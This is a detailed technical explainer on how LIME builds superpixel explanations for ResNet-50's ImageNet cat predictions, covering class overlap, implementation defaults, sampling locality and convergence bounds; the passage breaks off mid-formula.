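# Explaining a ResNet-50 cat prediction with LIME, and how far superpixel explanations can be relied on

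## The classifier and the cat label

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining one prediction of a machine-learning model. Given a photograph, it hides random sets of image regions, records how the model's score changes, and highlights the regions whose presence raised the score most. People typically use it to ask which parts of a picture led an image classifier to a label such as "tabby cat". The highlighted picture is easy to read, but a patch over the cat's face looks right whether or not the face had much effect on the score. How far the explanation can be trusted depends on the method, the classifier and the label, and the last two are more complicated than the phrase "a ResNet-50 cat prediction" suggests.

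### From a photograph to a thousand scores

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network with 50 layers of learned weights. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and computes how strongly each filter responds at each position. Early layers process the pixels, and their output feeds into later layers.

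Adding layers to a neural network can make it less accurate, even though the extra layers could simply pass their input along unchanged. In experiments by He and colleagues, a plain 34-layer network's top label was wrong for 28.54% of test photographs, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. The deeper network also did worse on the photographs it had trained on, which rules out overfitting as the cause. He and colleagues addressed the problem with skip connections, in which a block of layers receives an input $x$, computes some function $F(x)$, and outputs $F(x) + x$. If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push $F$ towards zero, which is apparently much easier than learning to copy the input. With skip connections, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%.

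ResNet-50 takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The image passes through one layer of large filters and then 16 blocks of three layers each, which shrink the grid of positions from 56 by 56 to 7 by 7. The network then averages each filter's output over those 49 positions, and a final layer turns the averages into 1,000 scores, one per class (1 + 48 + 1 makes the 50 layers). Because the averaging discards position, the scores don't show where in the photograph the evidence lay, and a method like LIME has to recover that from outside the network.

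The scores can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score of class $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The denominator includes every class's score, so the probability of "tabby" depends on the other 999 scores as well as its own.

The weights come from training on ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that began in 2010 and made the dataset a benchmark. The name "ImageNet" covers both a very large database of labelled images and the much smaller competition set. For ResNet-50, it nearly always means the competition set, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for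 ImageNet*. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that the network gives more probability to the labelled class of each training image. "Pretrained on ImageNet" means that somebody has already done this training and published the weights. A network loaded with those weights can only divide its probability among the 1,000 classes.

### Five classes for a cat

None of the 1,000 classes is "cat". The list has five kinds of domestic cat, usually numbered 281 (tabby), 282 (tiger cat), 283 (Persian), 284 (Siamese) and 285 (Egyptian cat). The wild cats follow, from cougar (286) to cheetah (293). Searching the class names for "cat" is a bad way to find these classes because it also returns the ring-tailed lemur (383), listed as "Madagascar cat", and the red panda (387), which has "bear cat" as another name. The numbering starts at zero and follows the order of the classes' identifiers in WordNet,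 the dictionary-like database from which ImageNet took its categories. ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2* has the same classes in a different order, beginning with the kit fox.

There are only five cat classes. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports 118 dog classes and states that the reasons for the choice of classes are not entirely clear. Black cats, Birmans and Abyssinians have no classes of their own.

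The two classes that fit most striped house cats also overlap. WordNet defines a tiger cat as "a cat having a striped coat" and a tabby as "a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black", and many cats fit both definitions. The people who checked ImageNet's labels couldn't resolve this overlap because they only confirmed that an object of the proposed class was in the picture and were not shown the alternatives. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, on the training images of both classes. OpenCLIP assigned 57.2% of the "tiger cat" images to tabby, 23.8% to tiger (the wild animal, class 292) and only 6.9% to tiger cat. Some of these assignments will be errors, but Kisel and colleagues take the 23.8% as a fair estimate of the share of real tigers in the class.

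*ChannelExplorer* (2025), a tool for visualising a network's inner activity, provides similar evidence. It split 50 "tiger cat" images into two clusters in a classifier's late layers, and one cluster consisted of tigers. So a highlighted patch of stripes under the label "tiger cat" may be evidence for either a striped pet or a tiger.

### How the cat classes compete

Softmax makes the class probabilities sum to 1, so a higher probability for one class leaves less for the others. Overlap between classes therefore matters more than it would if each class had an independent score. As an example, we can compare the network's output for a photograph of a grey striped cat with the striped flank hidden and with it shown. All the numbers in this example are invented.

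| Class | Score, stripes hidden | Score, stripes shown | Probability, stripes hidden | Probability, stripes shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 6 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Tiger cat | 5 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Egyptian cat | 4 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Persian and Siamese | 0 each | 0 each | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| The other 995 classes | unchanged | unchanged | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| All five cat classes added | | | 0.86 | 0.98 |

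Showing the stripes raised the tabby score from 6 to 7 but cut the tabby probability by more than half, because the tiger cat score rose more. An explanation of the tabby probability would therefore mark the stripes as evidence *against* tabby. If the user chose instead to explain the tiger cat probability, the raw tabby score or the sum of the five probabilities, the same stripes would be marked as evidence in favour, even though the photograph and the network had not changed.

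The general rule follows from differentiating softmax. For small changes $\Delta z$ in the scores,

$$\Delta p_k \approx p_k\left(\Delta z_k - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\right)$$

The sum on the right is the average score change over all classes, weighted by their current probabilities. A region raises the probability of "tabby" only if it raises the tabby score by more than that average. When most of the probability is on two or three similar cat classes, the average consists largely of the score gains of the competing classes, so ordinary cat features can have a negative sign.

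A user who wants to explain the "cat" prediction can come closest by adding the five cat probabilities. This removes the competition among the cat classes, but it also includes the tigers in the "tiger cat" class. To learn why the network prefers tabby to tiger cat, the user can explain the difference between the two scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities and so does not depend on the other 998 classes. Explaining a single class is simplest and can be a good choice, but a map for "tabby" shows what favors tabby over all other classes, including the other cats.

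Cat labels also compete with labels for other things. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set and found that 33.3% of the images deserve more than one label. One of their examples is a Persian cat photographed with a carton, which is also an ImageNet class. When students at Carleton College applied LIME to a ResNet for a class project, *LIME with the Cats and Dogs Dataset*, the network labelled a Birman cat sitting in a box "carton" with probability 0.64, which leaves at most 0.36 for all the cat classes together. It labelled an Abyssinian "horned viper" with probability 0.21. A user with such a photograph has to decide whether to explain the top-ranked label or a lower-ranked cat label.

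### Several networks under one name

"ResNet-50" names an architecture. The scores it gives an image also depend on its weights and on how the image is prepared, and more than one version of each is in use. Torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch machine-learning framework, offers two main sets of weights. PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation gives their accuracies and image preparation, and PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) describes how their training differed.

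| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation images with the right label first | 76.13% | 80.858% |
| Passes through the training set | 90 | 600 |
| Size of the training crops, in pixels | 224 | 176 |
| Label smoothing | no | 0.1 |
| Random erasing, mixup and cutmix | no | yes |
| Resizing before the central 224-pixel crop | 256 | 232 |

Both versions have 25,557,032 parameters. The largest single gain in accuracy, 1.8 points, came with longer training, although PyTorch warns that extra passes alone would add less.

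Several of the other changes matter more for explanations than for accuracy. Label smoothing trains the network towards a probability of about 0.9 for the right class instead of 1, so the two versions may well give quite different probabilities for the same obvious tabby. Random erasing blanks out a rectangle of a training image, cutmix pastes in a rectangle from another image, and mixup blends two images together. Only the second version was trained on images with pieces missing, and LIME works by hiding pieces, so the two could plausibly respond to it differently. Resizing also has an effect. The first version's crop keeps about 77% of a square photograph's area and the second's about 93%, so the first may cut off an ear near the edge that the second keeps.

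PyTorch also distributes quantized weights, which store the numbers at lower precision. Torchvision's code halves the grid at a slightly different point inside some blocks than the 2015 design does. Training is random, so two runs of the same recipe produce different weights. For most steps of the new recipe, PyTorch reports the best of three runs. Torchvision's DEFAULT option now loads the second version of the weights, while the first version, which PyTorch labels "old", is still available. A LIME map whose model is identified only as "ResNet-50" is therefore hard to reproduce, and two maps that disagree may come from two different functions.

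ResNet-50 is a standard test bed for explanation methods but no longer a leading classifier. EVA-02, the best model in the comparison by Volkov and colleagues, matches the original label on 91.33% of the 48,114 validation images that contain at least one ImageNet class. They also judge about 12% of the original validation labels to be wrong, so all of these accuracies measure agreement with labels that are sometimes wrong.

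### Four ways to judge a map

A saliency-style explanation is a map that scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one of the classifier's outputs for that image. LIME's highlighted regions are an explanation of this kind. Such a map shows where the important regions are, but not what about them mattered. A highlight on a cat's head, for example, could reflect the outline of the ears, the texture of the fur or something else in the same patch. People call these maps good for at least four different reasons, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

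Stability is how similar the explanations remain when something that should not matter changes. The usual example is the random seed, the number that determines which regions LIME hides. If one run on a photograph of a tabby highlights the ears and the forehead, and a second run with a new seed highlights the ears and a sofa cushion, the explanation is unstable, since neither the photograph nor the network changed. Stability is easy to measure, but a method can be stable without explaining the network's prediction, as a program that always highlighted the middle of the picture would be.

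Surrogate fit is how well LIME's linear model, the surrogate, reproduces the network's scores on images with some regions hidden. In the surrogate, each visible region adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate captures, with 1 as a perfect match. For example, suppose a cat's eyes fall in two separate regions, and the tabby probability is 0.8 when at least one eye is visible and 0.1 when neither is. Over the four possible cases, counted equally, the best linear model starts from 0.275 and adds 0.35 for each visible eye. It predicts 0.975 with both eyes visible, where the network's score is 0.8, and its R² is 0.67. The surrogate correctly shows that the eyes matter, but it can't represent that one eye is enough because it adds the same amount for each.

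Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a map of image regions, this means how well the highlighted regions match those that affect the classifier's score. If the map highlights the cat's face, and hiding the face lowers the tabby probability from 0.8 to 0.2 while hiding an equally large piece of sofa lowers it only to 0.78, that is evidence for the map. It isn't proof, because hiding the face means replacing it with something else, and the replacement may cause some of the drop. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness for deep networks while no ground truth exists. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, adds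 that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that conclusions can vary with the task and the model. These problems don't seem specific to text.

Plausibility is how well the highlighted regions match what a person thinks is relevant. Almost anyone would find a map that picks out a cat's eyes, ears and whiskers plausible, even if the network got most of its score from a litter tray in the corner. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it.

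The Carleton students' Birman may show the opposite combination, a map that is implausible but faithful. LIME's map for "carton" highlighted the cat, along with stray corners of boxes in the background, which is a very implausible explanation. LIME may have been wrong, but some of ImageNet's photographs show cats sitting in boxes, and a network could have learned the association. If it did, the map would be faithful. The students concluded that a user looking at the map could not readily tell whether the fault lay with ResNet, with LIME or with both.

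## How LIME produces the highlighted regions

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME to help people decide whether to trust a classifier's prediction enough to act on it, or the whole model enough to deploy it. Test accuracy is a poor guide to either if the test data share the flaws of the training data. In one of the paper's examples, a text classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME's explanations gave high weight to words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the accuracy depended partly on a quirk of the dataset.

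The paper first defines an explanation in general terms. Let $f$ be the function to explain, such as ResNet-50's tabby probability, and let $x$ be the photograph. LIME looks through a family $G$ of simple models and picks

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \left[ L(g) + C(g) \right]$$

The term $L(g)$ measures how badly the simple model $g$ reproduces $f$ on altered copies of $x$, with more weight on copies closer to the original. The term $C(g)$ penalises complicated explanations. "Local" in LIME's name means that $g$ only has to match $f$ near $x$. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the inputs and outputs of $f$, so it treats ResNet-50 like any other classifier.

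For images, $g$ is a linear model whose inputs are the presence or absence of each superpixel, so it cannot represent some explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No selection of superpixels can explain that label because the whole picture is sepia. A network that recognised house cats partly from indoor lighting would cause the same problem.

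Most people run LIME through its Python package, which differs from the paper in several ways. LIME's official reference lists many of the default settings. The rest, including those for segmentation and the ridge penalty, appear only in the code. uithub has a copy of the code for version 0.2.0.1.

### Cutting the photograph into superpixels

A 224-pixel square photograph has 50,176 pixels, and hiding one of them would hardly change the model's score. LIME therefore groups the pixels into tens or hundreds of superpixels, whose edges tend to follow edges in the picture. By default, the LIME package makes them with quickshift, an algorithm in the scikit-image library. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes how quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for position and three for colour, and looks for peaks in the density of these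 points.

It begins by computing a density for each pixel $u$:

$$P(u) = \sum_v \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert s_u - s_v \rVert^2 + \lVert c_u - c_v \rVert^2}{2k^2}\right)$$

Here $s$ is a pixel's position, $c$ is its colour and $k$ is the kernel size, which LIME sets to 4. The sum covers the pixels $v$ in a square window that reaches $3k = 12$ pixels in each direction. A pixel has a high density if many pixels near it have a similar colour. A pixel of the same colour adds 0.61 to the sum if it is four pixels away, but only 0.01 if it is twelve pixels away.

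The algorithm then links each pixel to the closest pixel with a higher density, again measuring closeness by both position and colour. Each chain of links ends at a local density peak, and all the pixels whose chains end at the same peak form one superpixel.

The other two settings are a ratio of 0.2 and a maximum distance of 200. Quickshift multiplies the colours by the ratio before comparing them, which gives position more weight. Lightness runs from 0 to 100, so a dark stripe that differs from the pale fur beside it by 40 points of lightness counts as 8 pixels away. Whether a tabby's stripes get their own superpixels therefore depends on their contrast and width. Quickshift also breaks any link longer than the maximum distance, which leaves more and smaller superpixels. pydocs' *quickshift* page gives scikit-image's default as 10. LIME's 200 apparently never breaks a link, because scikit-image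 only looks for a denser pixel inside the 12-pixel window, where two pixels can be at most about 60 apart, even with opposite colours.

The user doesn't choose the number of superpixels directly. A notebook on nbviewer that applies LIME's settings to one image produces 68 superpixels. According to *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation* (2022), multiplying the kernel size or the maximum distance by $\kappa$ divides the number of superpixels by roughly $\kappa^2$. For the maximum distance, this rule can hold only while the limit is low enough to break links. The same reasoning suggests that photographs should be cropped to ResNet-50's input size before LIME runs. Under the same settings, a photograph five times as wide and five times as high would have roughly 25 times as many superpixels, which could easily exceed the 1,000 perturbed images that LIME uses to estimate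 their coefficients.

SLIC is the most common alternative to quickshift. scikit-image describes it as k-means clustering on colour and position. The user chooses an approximate number of superpixels, and SLIC places that many centres on a regular grid, about 32 pixels apart for 50 superpixels in a ResNet-50 input. It then assigns each pixel to the nearest centre in colour and position, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats these two steps several times. SLIC's superpixels are usually more even in size than quickshift's because it compares each centre only with nearby pixels. The choice of algorithm matters because LIME gives each superpixel only one coefficient, so if the segmentation joins a cat's ear to the curtain behind it, no later step can separate them.

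### Hiding regions at random

After dividing the photograph into $d$ superpixels, LIME draws 1,000 masks. Each mask $z_i$ is a list of $d$ zeros and ones, where each entry is 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The code then sets every entry of the first mask to 1, so that the data always include the unaltered photograph.

LIME turns each mask into a perturbed image. For a pixel $u$ in superpixel $j$, the new value is

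$$x_{i,u} = z_{i,j}\,\xi_u + (1 - z_{i,j})\,\bar{\xi}_u$$

where $\xi$ is the original photograph and $\bar{\xi}$ is the fill. If superpixel $j$ is shown, the pixel keeps its value, and otherwise it takes the fill's. The default fill is the mean colour of the superpixel in question. A comment in the code describes it as the mean colour of the image, but the code beneath the comment averages each superpixel separately. A hidden patch of tabby fur thus becomes a flat grey-brown patch of the same outline. A patch of blank wall barely changes, and Garreau and Mardaoui note that a region can get a coefficient near zero for this reason even when it matters to the prediction.

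ResNet-50 then scores all 1,000 perturbed images, which takes most of the computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain each prediction from Google's Inception image classifier. The package requires a function that returns a probability for every class. By default, it explains the five most probable classes and ignores any labels the user supplies. For a striped cat, one run will often explain both "tabby" and "tiger cat", using the same perturbed images but a separate linear model for each. To explain a class outside the top five, the user has to switch off the top-five option. To explain the sum of the five cat probabilities, or the difference between two raw scores, the user can supply a function that returns that number as its own column.

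### Weighting the images and fitting the surrogate

Some perturbed images keep most of the cat and others keep very little. LIME weights them by

$$\pi_i = e^{-D_i^2/(2\nu^2)}, \qquad D_i = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{1} \cdot z_i}{\lVert \mathbf{1} \rVert\, \lVert z_i \rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the mask that shows everything and the bandwidth $\nu$ is 0.25. $D_i$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. If a mask hides $s$ of the $d$ superpixels, the product $\mathbf{1} \cdot z_i$ is $d - s$ and the two lengths are $\sqrt{d}$ and $\sqrt{d-s}$, so the distance simplifies to

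$$D_i = 1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}$$

Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the weight depends only on the share of superpixels hidden. Hiding the cat's face gives an image the same weight as hiding an equal number of carpet superpixels, even though the image without the face looks much less like the original. The sizes of the hidden superpixels don't affect the weight.

The last computation is a weighted ridge regression. LIME chooses an intercept $\beta_0$ and coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_d$ that minimise

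$$\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \pi_i \left(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{i,j}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j^2$$

where $y_i$ is ResNet-50's probability for the perturbed image $i$. The first part is the ordinary squared error, with more weight on some images than on others. The second part is the ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, and the package sets $\lambda$ to 1. With 50 superpixels the weights of 1,000 images add up to about 500, and the penalty then shrinks the coefficients by less than 1%. It matters more when the total weight is small.

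### Choosing what to highlight

The package ranks the superpixels by the size of their coefficients, discards those with negative coefficients and highlights the first five that remain. The default threshold is zero, so a region with a coefficient of 0.001 can be highlighted in the same way as one with 0.4. If ResNet-50 gave nearly the same score to all 1,000 perturbed images, the user would probably still see five highlighted regions. The number of regions is a display setting, and asking for ten would make the same explanation look broader.

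Users can ask the package to show positive regions in green and negative ones in red. VisuaLIME, a later implementation, calls this colouring somewhat misleading because its strength depends on the brightness of the image and not on the coefficients. To find out how much the regions differ, users have to read the coefficients. The package also stores the surrogate's R² and its prediction for the original photograph, but neither appears on the highlighted picture.

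The setting `num_features` is easy to misread because it appears in two steps. In the display step it only limits how many regions the user sees, but in the fitting step it limits how many the surrogate can use. The fitting default is 100,000, so the surrogate normally keeps every superpixel. If the fitting value is six or less, the package adds superpixels to the surrogate one at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the fit most.

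The package and the 2016 paper differ at nearly every step:

| Step | 2016 paper | Python package |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | any standard algorithm | quickshift |
| Number of superpixels shown | random, all numbers equally likely | random, usually close to half |
| Fill | grey | mean colour of the superpixel |
| Distance | Euclidean, for images | cosine, between masks |
| Linear model | a lasso regression picks the superpixels, then least squares | ridge regression on all superpixels |
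| Regions displayed | positive ones among the 10 picked | the top 5 positive ones |

Other implementations have their own defaults. The R version documented in R-universe's *Package 'lime'* requests 50 superpixels and fills the hidden ones with grey. DEEL-AI's LIME implementation uses only 150 perturbed images. The term "LIME explanation", like "ResNet-50", is therefore vague unless the writer gives the implementation and settings.

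### A cat in three regions

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a photograph with just three superpixels (the cat's head, its body and the background), which has only eight possible masks. The probabilities below are invented, and a 1 means the region is shown.

| Head | Body | Background | Tabby probability | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.805 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.795 |
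| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.605 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.595 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.205 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.195 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.005 |

Suppose all eight images have equal weight and there is no ridge penalty. Each coefficient is then the average probability with the region shown minus the average with it hidden. For the head, the averages are 0.70 and 0.10, which gives a coefficient of 0.60. The body's averages are 0.50 and 0.30, for a coefficient of 0.20, and the background's are 0.405 and 0.395, for a coefficient of 0.01. The surrogate fits very well, with an R² of 0.99, though its intercept is −0.005, so it predicts a slightly negative probability when every region is hidden.

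Averaging can conceal how a region affects the prediction for the actual photograph. Hiding the background in that photograph raises the tabby probability from 0.80 to 0.84, so the background counts against "tabby" there. But its coefficient is positive, because showing the background adds 0.04 when only the head or only the body is visible, and these two gains outweigh the one loss. LIME's display would highlight all three regions, since all three coefficients are positive and there are fewer than five of them.

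LIME's own weighting changes this result. With three superpixels, the default kernel gives a weight of 1 to the full photograph, 0.76 to images with one region hidden, 0.24 to images with two hidden, and almost nothing to the image with all three hidden. Refitting the surrogate with these weights gives coefficients of about 0.61 for the head, 0.21 for the body and −0.003 for the background. The background coefficient now has the right sign, and LIME no longer highlights that region.

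On the eight equally weighted images, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ would cut every coefficient by a third, to 0.40, 0.13 and 0.007. If LIME drew 1,000 masks for this photograph, each of the eight images would appear about 125 times, and the penalty would have almost no effect.

### How local the explanation is

The kernel could correct the background's sign because one in eight masks showed the full photograph and three in eight hid only one region. In a real segmentation, almost no masks are that close to the original. With 50 superpixels, each shown with probability 1/2, about 97% of masks hide 18 to 32 of them.

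| Superpixels hidden, of 50 | Chance of hiding this many or fewer | Weight, cosine distance | Weight, Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 in a billion | 0.98 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 18 | 3% | 0.73 | 3 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| 25 | 56% | 0.50 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 32 | 98% | 0.28 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹² |

Both weights use the default bandwidth of 0.25. An image with at most five superpixels hidden would turn up by chance in about one run in half a million. The original photograph is always included, but it accounts for only about 0.2% of the total weight. Nearly all the other images used to fit the surrogate have roughly half of their superpixels hidden, and the kernel gives them fairly similar weights. Using more superpixels makes this worse, because the share hidden stays even closer to one half. With 100 superpixels, nearly all the weights are between 0.34 and 0.67.

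A coefficient therefore estimates how much a region, such as the cat's ear, adds to the cat score on average when about half of the rest of the picture is missing. Most users probably want to know how the score would change if only the ear were removed from the original photograph. The two values can be similar, as they are for the head in the three-region example, but they can also differ considerably. If either the face or the stripes are enough for ResNet-50 to predict "cat" and both are present, removing the face alone may change the score little. The face will still have a large coefficient, because many of the perturbed images lack most of the stripes.

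In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) took a photograph that ResNet-50 labelled "hyena" with probability 99.46% and divided it into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels. As the number of superpixels rose, the range of the network's scores for the perturbed images narrowed. This left little variation for the linear model to fit, so its coefficients shrank and became more alike, and the map no longer highlighted any clear part of the picture.

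The package has this problem even though the paper's sampling scheme would largely avoid it. In the paper, LIME first picks how many superpixels to show, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. If it never picks the same superpixel twice, about 12% of the masks for a photograph with 50 superpixels would hide five or fewer.

Rashid and colleagues propose a similar method, which samples images with each possible number of shown superpixels equally often. It then multiplies each image's weight by a correction factor so that the oversampling doesn't bias the result. This guarantees that some perturbed images are close to the original. But for an image with five of 50 superpixels hidden, their formula gives a factor of about one ten-millionth, so the surrogate still mostly describes images with about half their superpixels hidden. Their method makes better use of a limited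 number of samples, but it isn't meant to make the explanation more local.

Narrowing the bandwidth doesn't solve the problem either. At a bandwidth of 0.05, an image with half its superpixels hidden has a weight of about 0.00000004. Distant images then hardly affect the fit, but narrowing the bandwidth doesn't add closer ones, and the ridge penalty influences the coefficients most.

### Why the choice of distance matters

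Changing the distance from cosine to Euclidean has the same effect, but much more strongly. The Euclidean distance between a mask and the all-ones mask is $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of superpixels hidden. With 25 superpixels hidden, the Euclidean distance is 5, while the cosine distance is 0.29. At a bandwidth of 0.25, the Euclidean distance gives a weight of $\exp(-25/0.125) = \exp(-200)$, which is effectively zero. Even an image with one superpixel hidden has a weight of only 0.0003.

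In that case only the original image has any real weight, and the intercept alone can match its score. The ridge penalty therefore shrinks all the coefficients almost to zero. Their tiny remaining values depend almost entirely on whichever masks happened to hide the fewest superpixels, since each additional hidden superpixel cuts an image's weight by a factor of about 3,000. The package would still highlight up to five regions, because even a coefficient of 10⁻⁵⁰ is above its threshold of zero.

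Euclidean distance works if the bandwidth grows with the number of inputs. For tabular data, LIME uses it with a default bandwidth of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. For 50 superpixels, the same rule would give a bandwidth of 5.3, and an image with half of them hidden would have a sensible weight of 0.64. DEEL-AI uses Euclidean distance for images with a default bandwidth of 45, and its documentation warns that a bandwidth badly matched to the input size makes all the similarities close to zero.

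An overly large bandwidth is less harmful. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image* wraps the Python package and sets the bandwidth to 25, a hundred times the usual value. If the cosine distance is kept, every perturbed image has a weight above 0.999, so the fit is effectively unweighted. With 50 or more superpixels, this probably changes the map only slightly, because the default weights already have little effect.

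The 2016 paper writes the kernel as $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, and so do Rashid and colleagues, who also give $\sigma$ as 0.25. The package's code uses $\exp(-D^2/(2\sigma^2))$ instead. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the published formula gives a half-hidden image a weight of 0.25, while the package gives it 0.50.

### Where the randomness enters

The package uses random numbers in two places, and either can change the map from one run to the next.

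One source of randomness in LIME's explanation is which masks it draws. Fifty superpixels allow about $10^{15}$ masks, but LIME draws only 1,000 of them, and a new random seed gives a new set. LIME estimates the coefficients from that sample. With unlimited masks, they would settle at fixed values, called the limit explanation.

Quickshift is a less obvious source of randomness. It links pixels to nearby pixels of higher density, but in a patch of evenly coloured wall, a pixel's neighbours may all have exactly the same density as it does. To break such ties, scikit-image adds a very small random number to each density, with a standard deviation of 0.00001. This can move the boundaries of superpixels in evenly coloured areas and sometimes change how many there are. Coefficients from two runs with different random numbers can't be compared one by one, since they may belong to different regions.

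In the LIME package, `random_state` controls the masks and `random_seed` controls quickshift. If the user leaves `random_seed` empty, the package uses `random_state` to pick a whole number from 0 to 999 for it, so fixing `random_state` is enough to fix both. Setting only `random_seed` keeps the superpixels the same, but the masks still vary. Even with `random_state` fixed, two successive calls to the same explainer can give different results, because the second call continues the sequence of random numbers where the first one stopped. To repeat a run exactly, the user has to create a new explainer with the same `random_state`.

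The scikit-image version can also affect whether the superpixels change between runs. Newer versions call quickshift's seed `rng` and set it to 42 by default. LIME's code drops any setting whose name quickshift doesn't recognise, so with these versions `random_seed` apparently has no effect, and every run on the same photograph starts from the same superpixels. Only the masks then vary between runs. This is also true with SLIC, which needs no random numbers because its starting points form a regular grid.

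## What mathematical analysis proves

LIME estimates its coefficients from a random sample of masks. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, for the image version of LIME, these estimates converge as the sample grows, and they derived the values the estimates converge to. Their main theorem assumes nothing about the classifier except that its output stays within fixed limits, so it applies to ResNet-50's probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1.

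### Convergence, and the sample size it needs

Let $\beta$ be the limit explanation for a fixed photograph, segmentation and fill, $\hat\beta_n$ the coefficients from $n$ perturbed images, and $d$ the number of superpixels. For an output between 0 and 1 and a tolerance $\epsilon$ of at most 1, the theorem guarantees that $\hat\beta_n$ is within $\epsilon$ of $\beta$, except with probability $\eta$, whenever

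$$n \ge \frac{2^{21}\, d^7\, e^{4/\nu^2}}{\epsilon^2} \log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

The distance here is the square root of the summed squared errors, so no single coefficient can be off by more than $\epsilon$. The proof leaves out the ridge penalty, which has little effect at the default settings.

With 50 superpixels and the default bandwidth of 0.25, $d^7$ is about $8 \times 10^{11}$ and $e^{4/\nu^2}$ is about $6 \times 10^{27}$, so their product is about $5 \times 10^{39}$. With the constants included, the theorem's bound is about $10^{49}$ perturbed images for a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Fifty superpixels allow only about $10^{15}$ different masks, and scoring each one once would be enough to compute the limit explanation exactly. The theorem proves that LIME converges but gives no usable sample size. Garreau and Mardaoui name the dependence on $d$ and $\nu$ as the theorem's main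 limitation.

Most of the excess comes from worst-case reasoning about the weights. The proof allows for every perturbed image having the smallest possible weight, about 0.0003, which belongs to the image with everything hidden. Nearly all real perturbed images have weights around one half. The proof uses the smallest weight to bound the size of the inverse of a matrix that records how often pairs of superpixels appear together. For 50 superpixels, the bound is 3.6 billion, while the true value is roughly 120, and the sample-size formula raises the bound to the fourth power. With the true value, the formula would still give about $10^{19}$ images, so other steps are loose too.

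In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) prove a far larger bound that includes the ridge penalty. For the same settings, its factors for superpixels and bandwidth come to about $10^{191}$. They attribute LIME's slow convergence to tiny weights, which is right for the Euclidean-distance kernel they analyse but doesn't apply to the package's default cosine distance. They also propose drawing masks near the original image more often instead of weighting them, and their bound for this method is exponentially smaller. Both bounds are upper limits, so comparing them can't show how many images either method needs.

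Milder guarantees exist for other goals. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) look for the best linear explanation that uses at most $k$ features. The proven sample size for their exact solver grows only polynomially in $k$ and the desired precision, and logarithmically in the number of features. It does not depend on how tightly the samples cluster around the original. But the guarantee limits the explanation's error, and two linear models with equally small errors can have different coefficients.

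### The value of the limit

Garreau and Mardaoui also give a formula for the limit explanation. Let $f$ be the classifier's score for a perturbed image, $\pi$ that image's weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all masks. The coefficient of superpixel $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{c}\left(\sigma_1\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f] + \sigma_2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f] + \sigma_3 \sum_{k \ne j} \mathbb{E}[\pi z_k f]\right)$$

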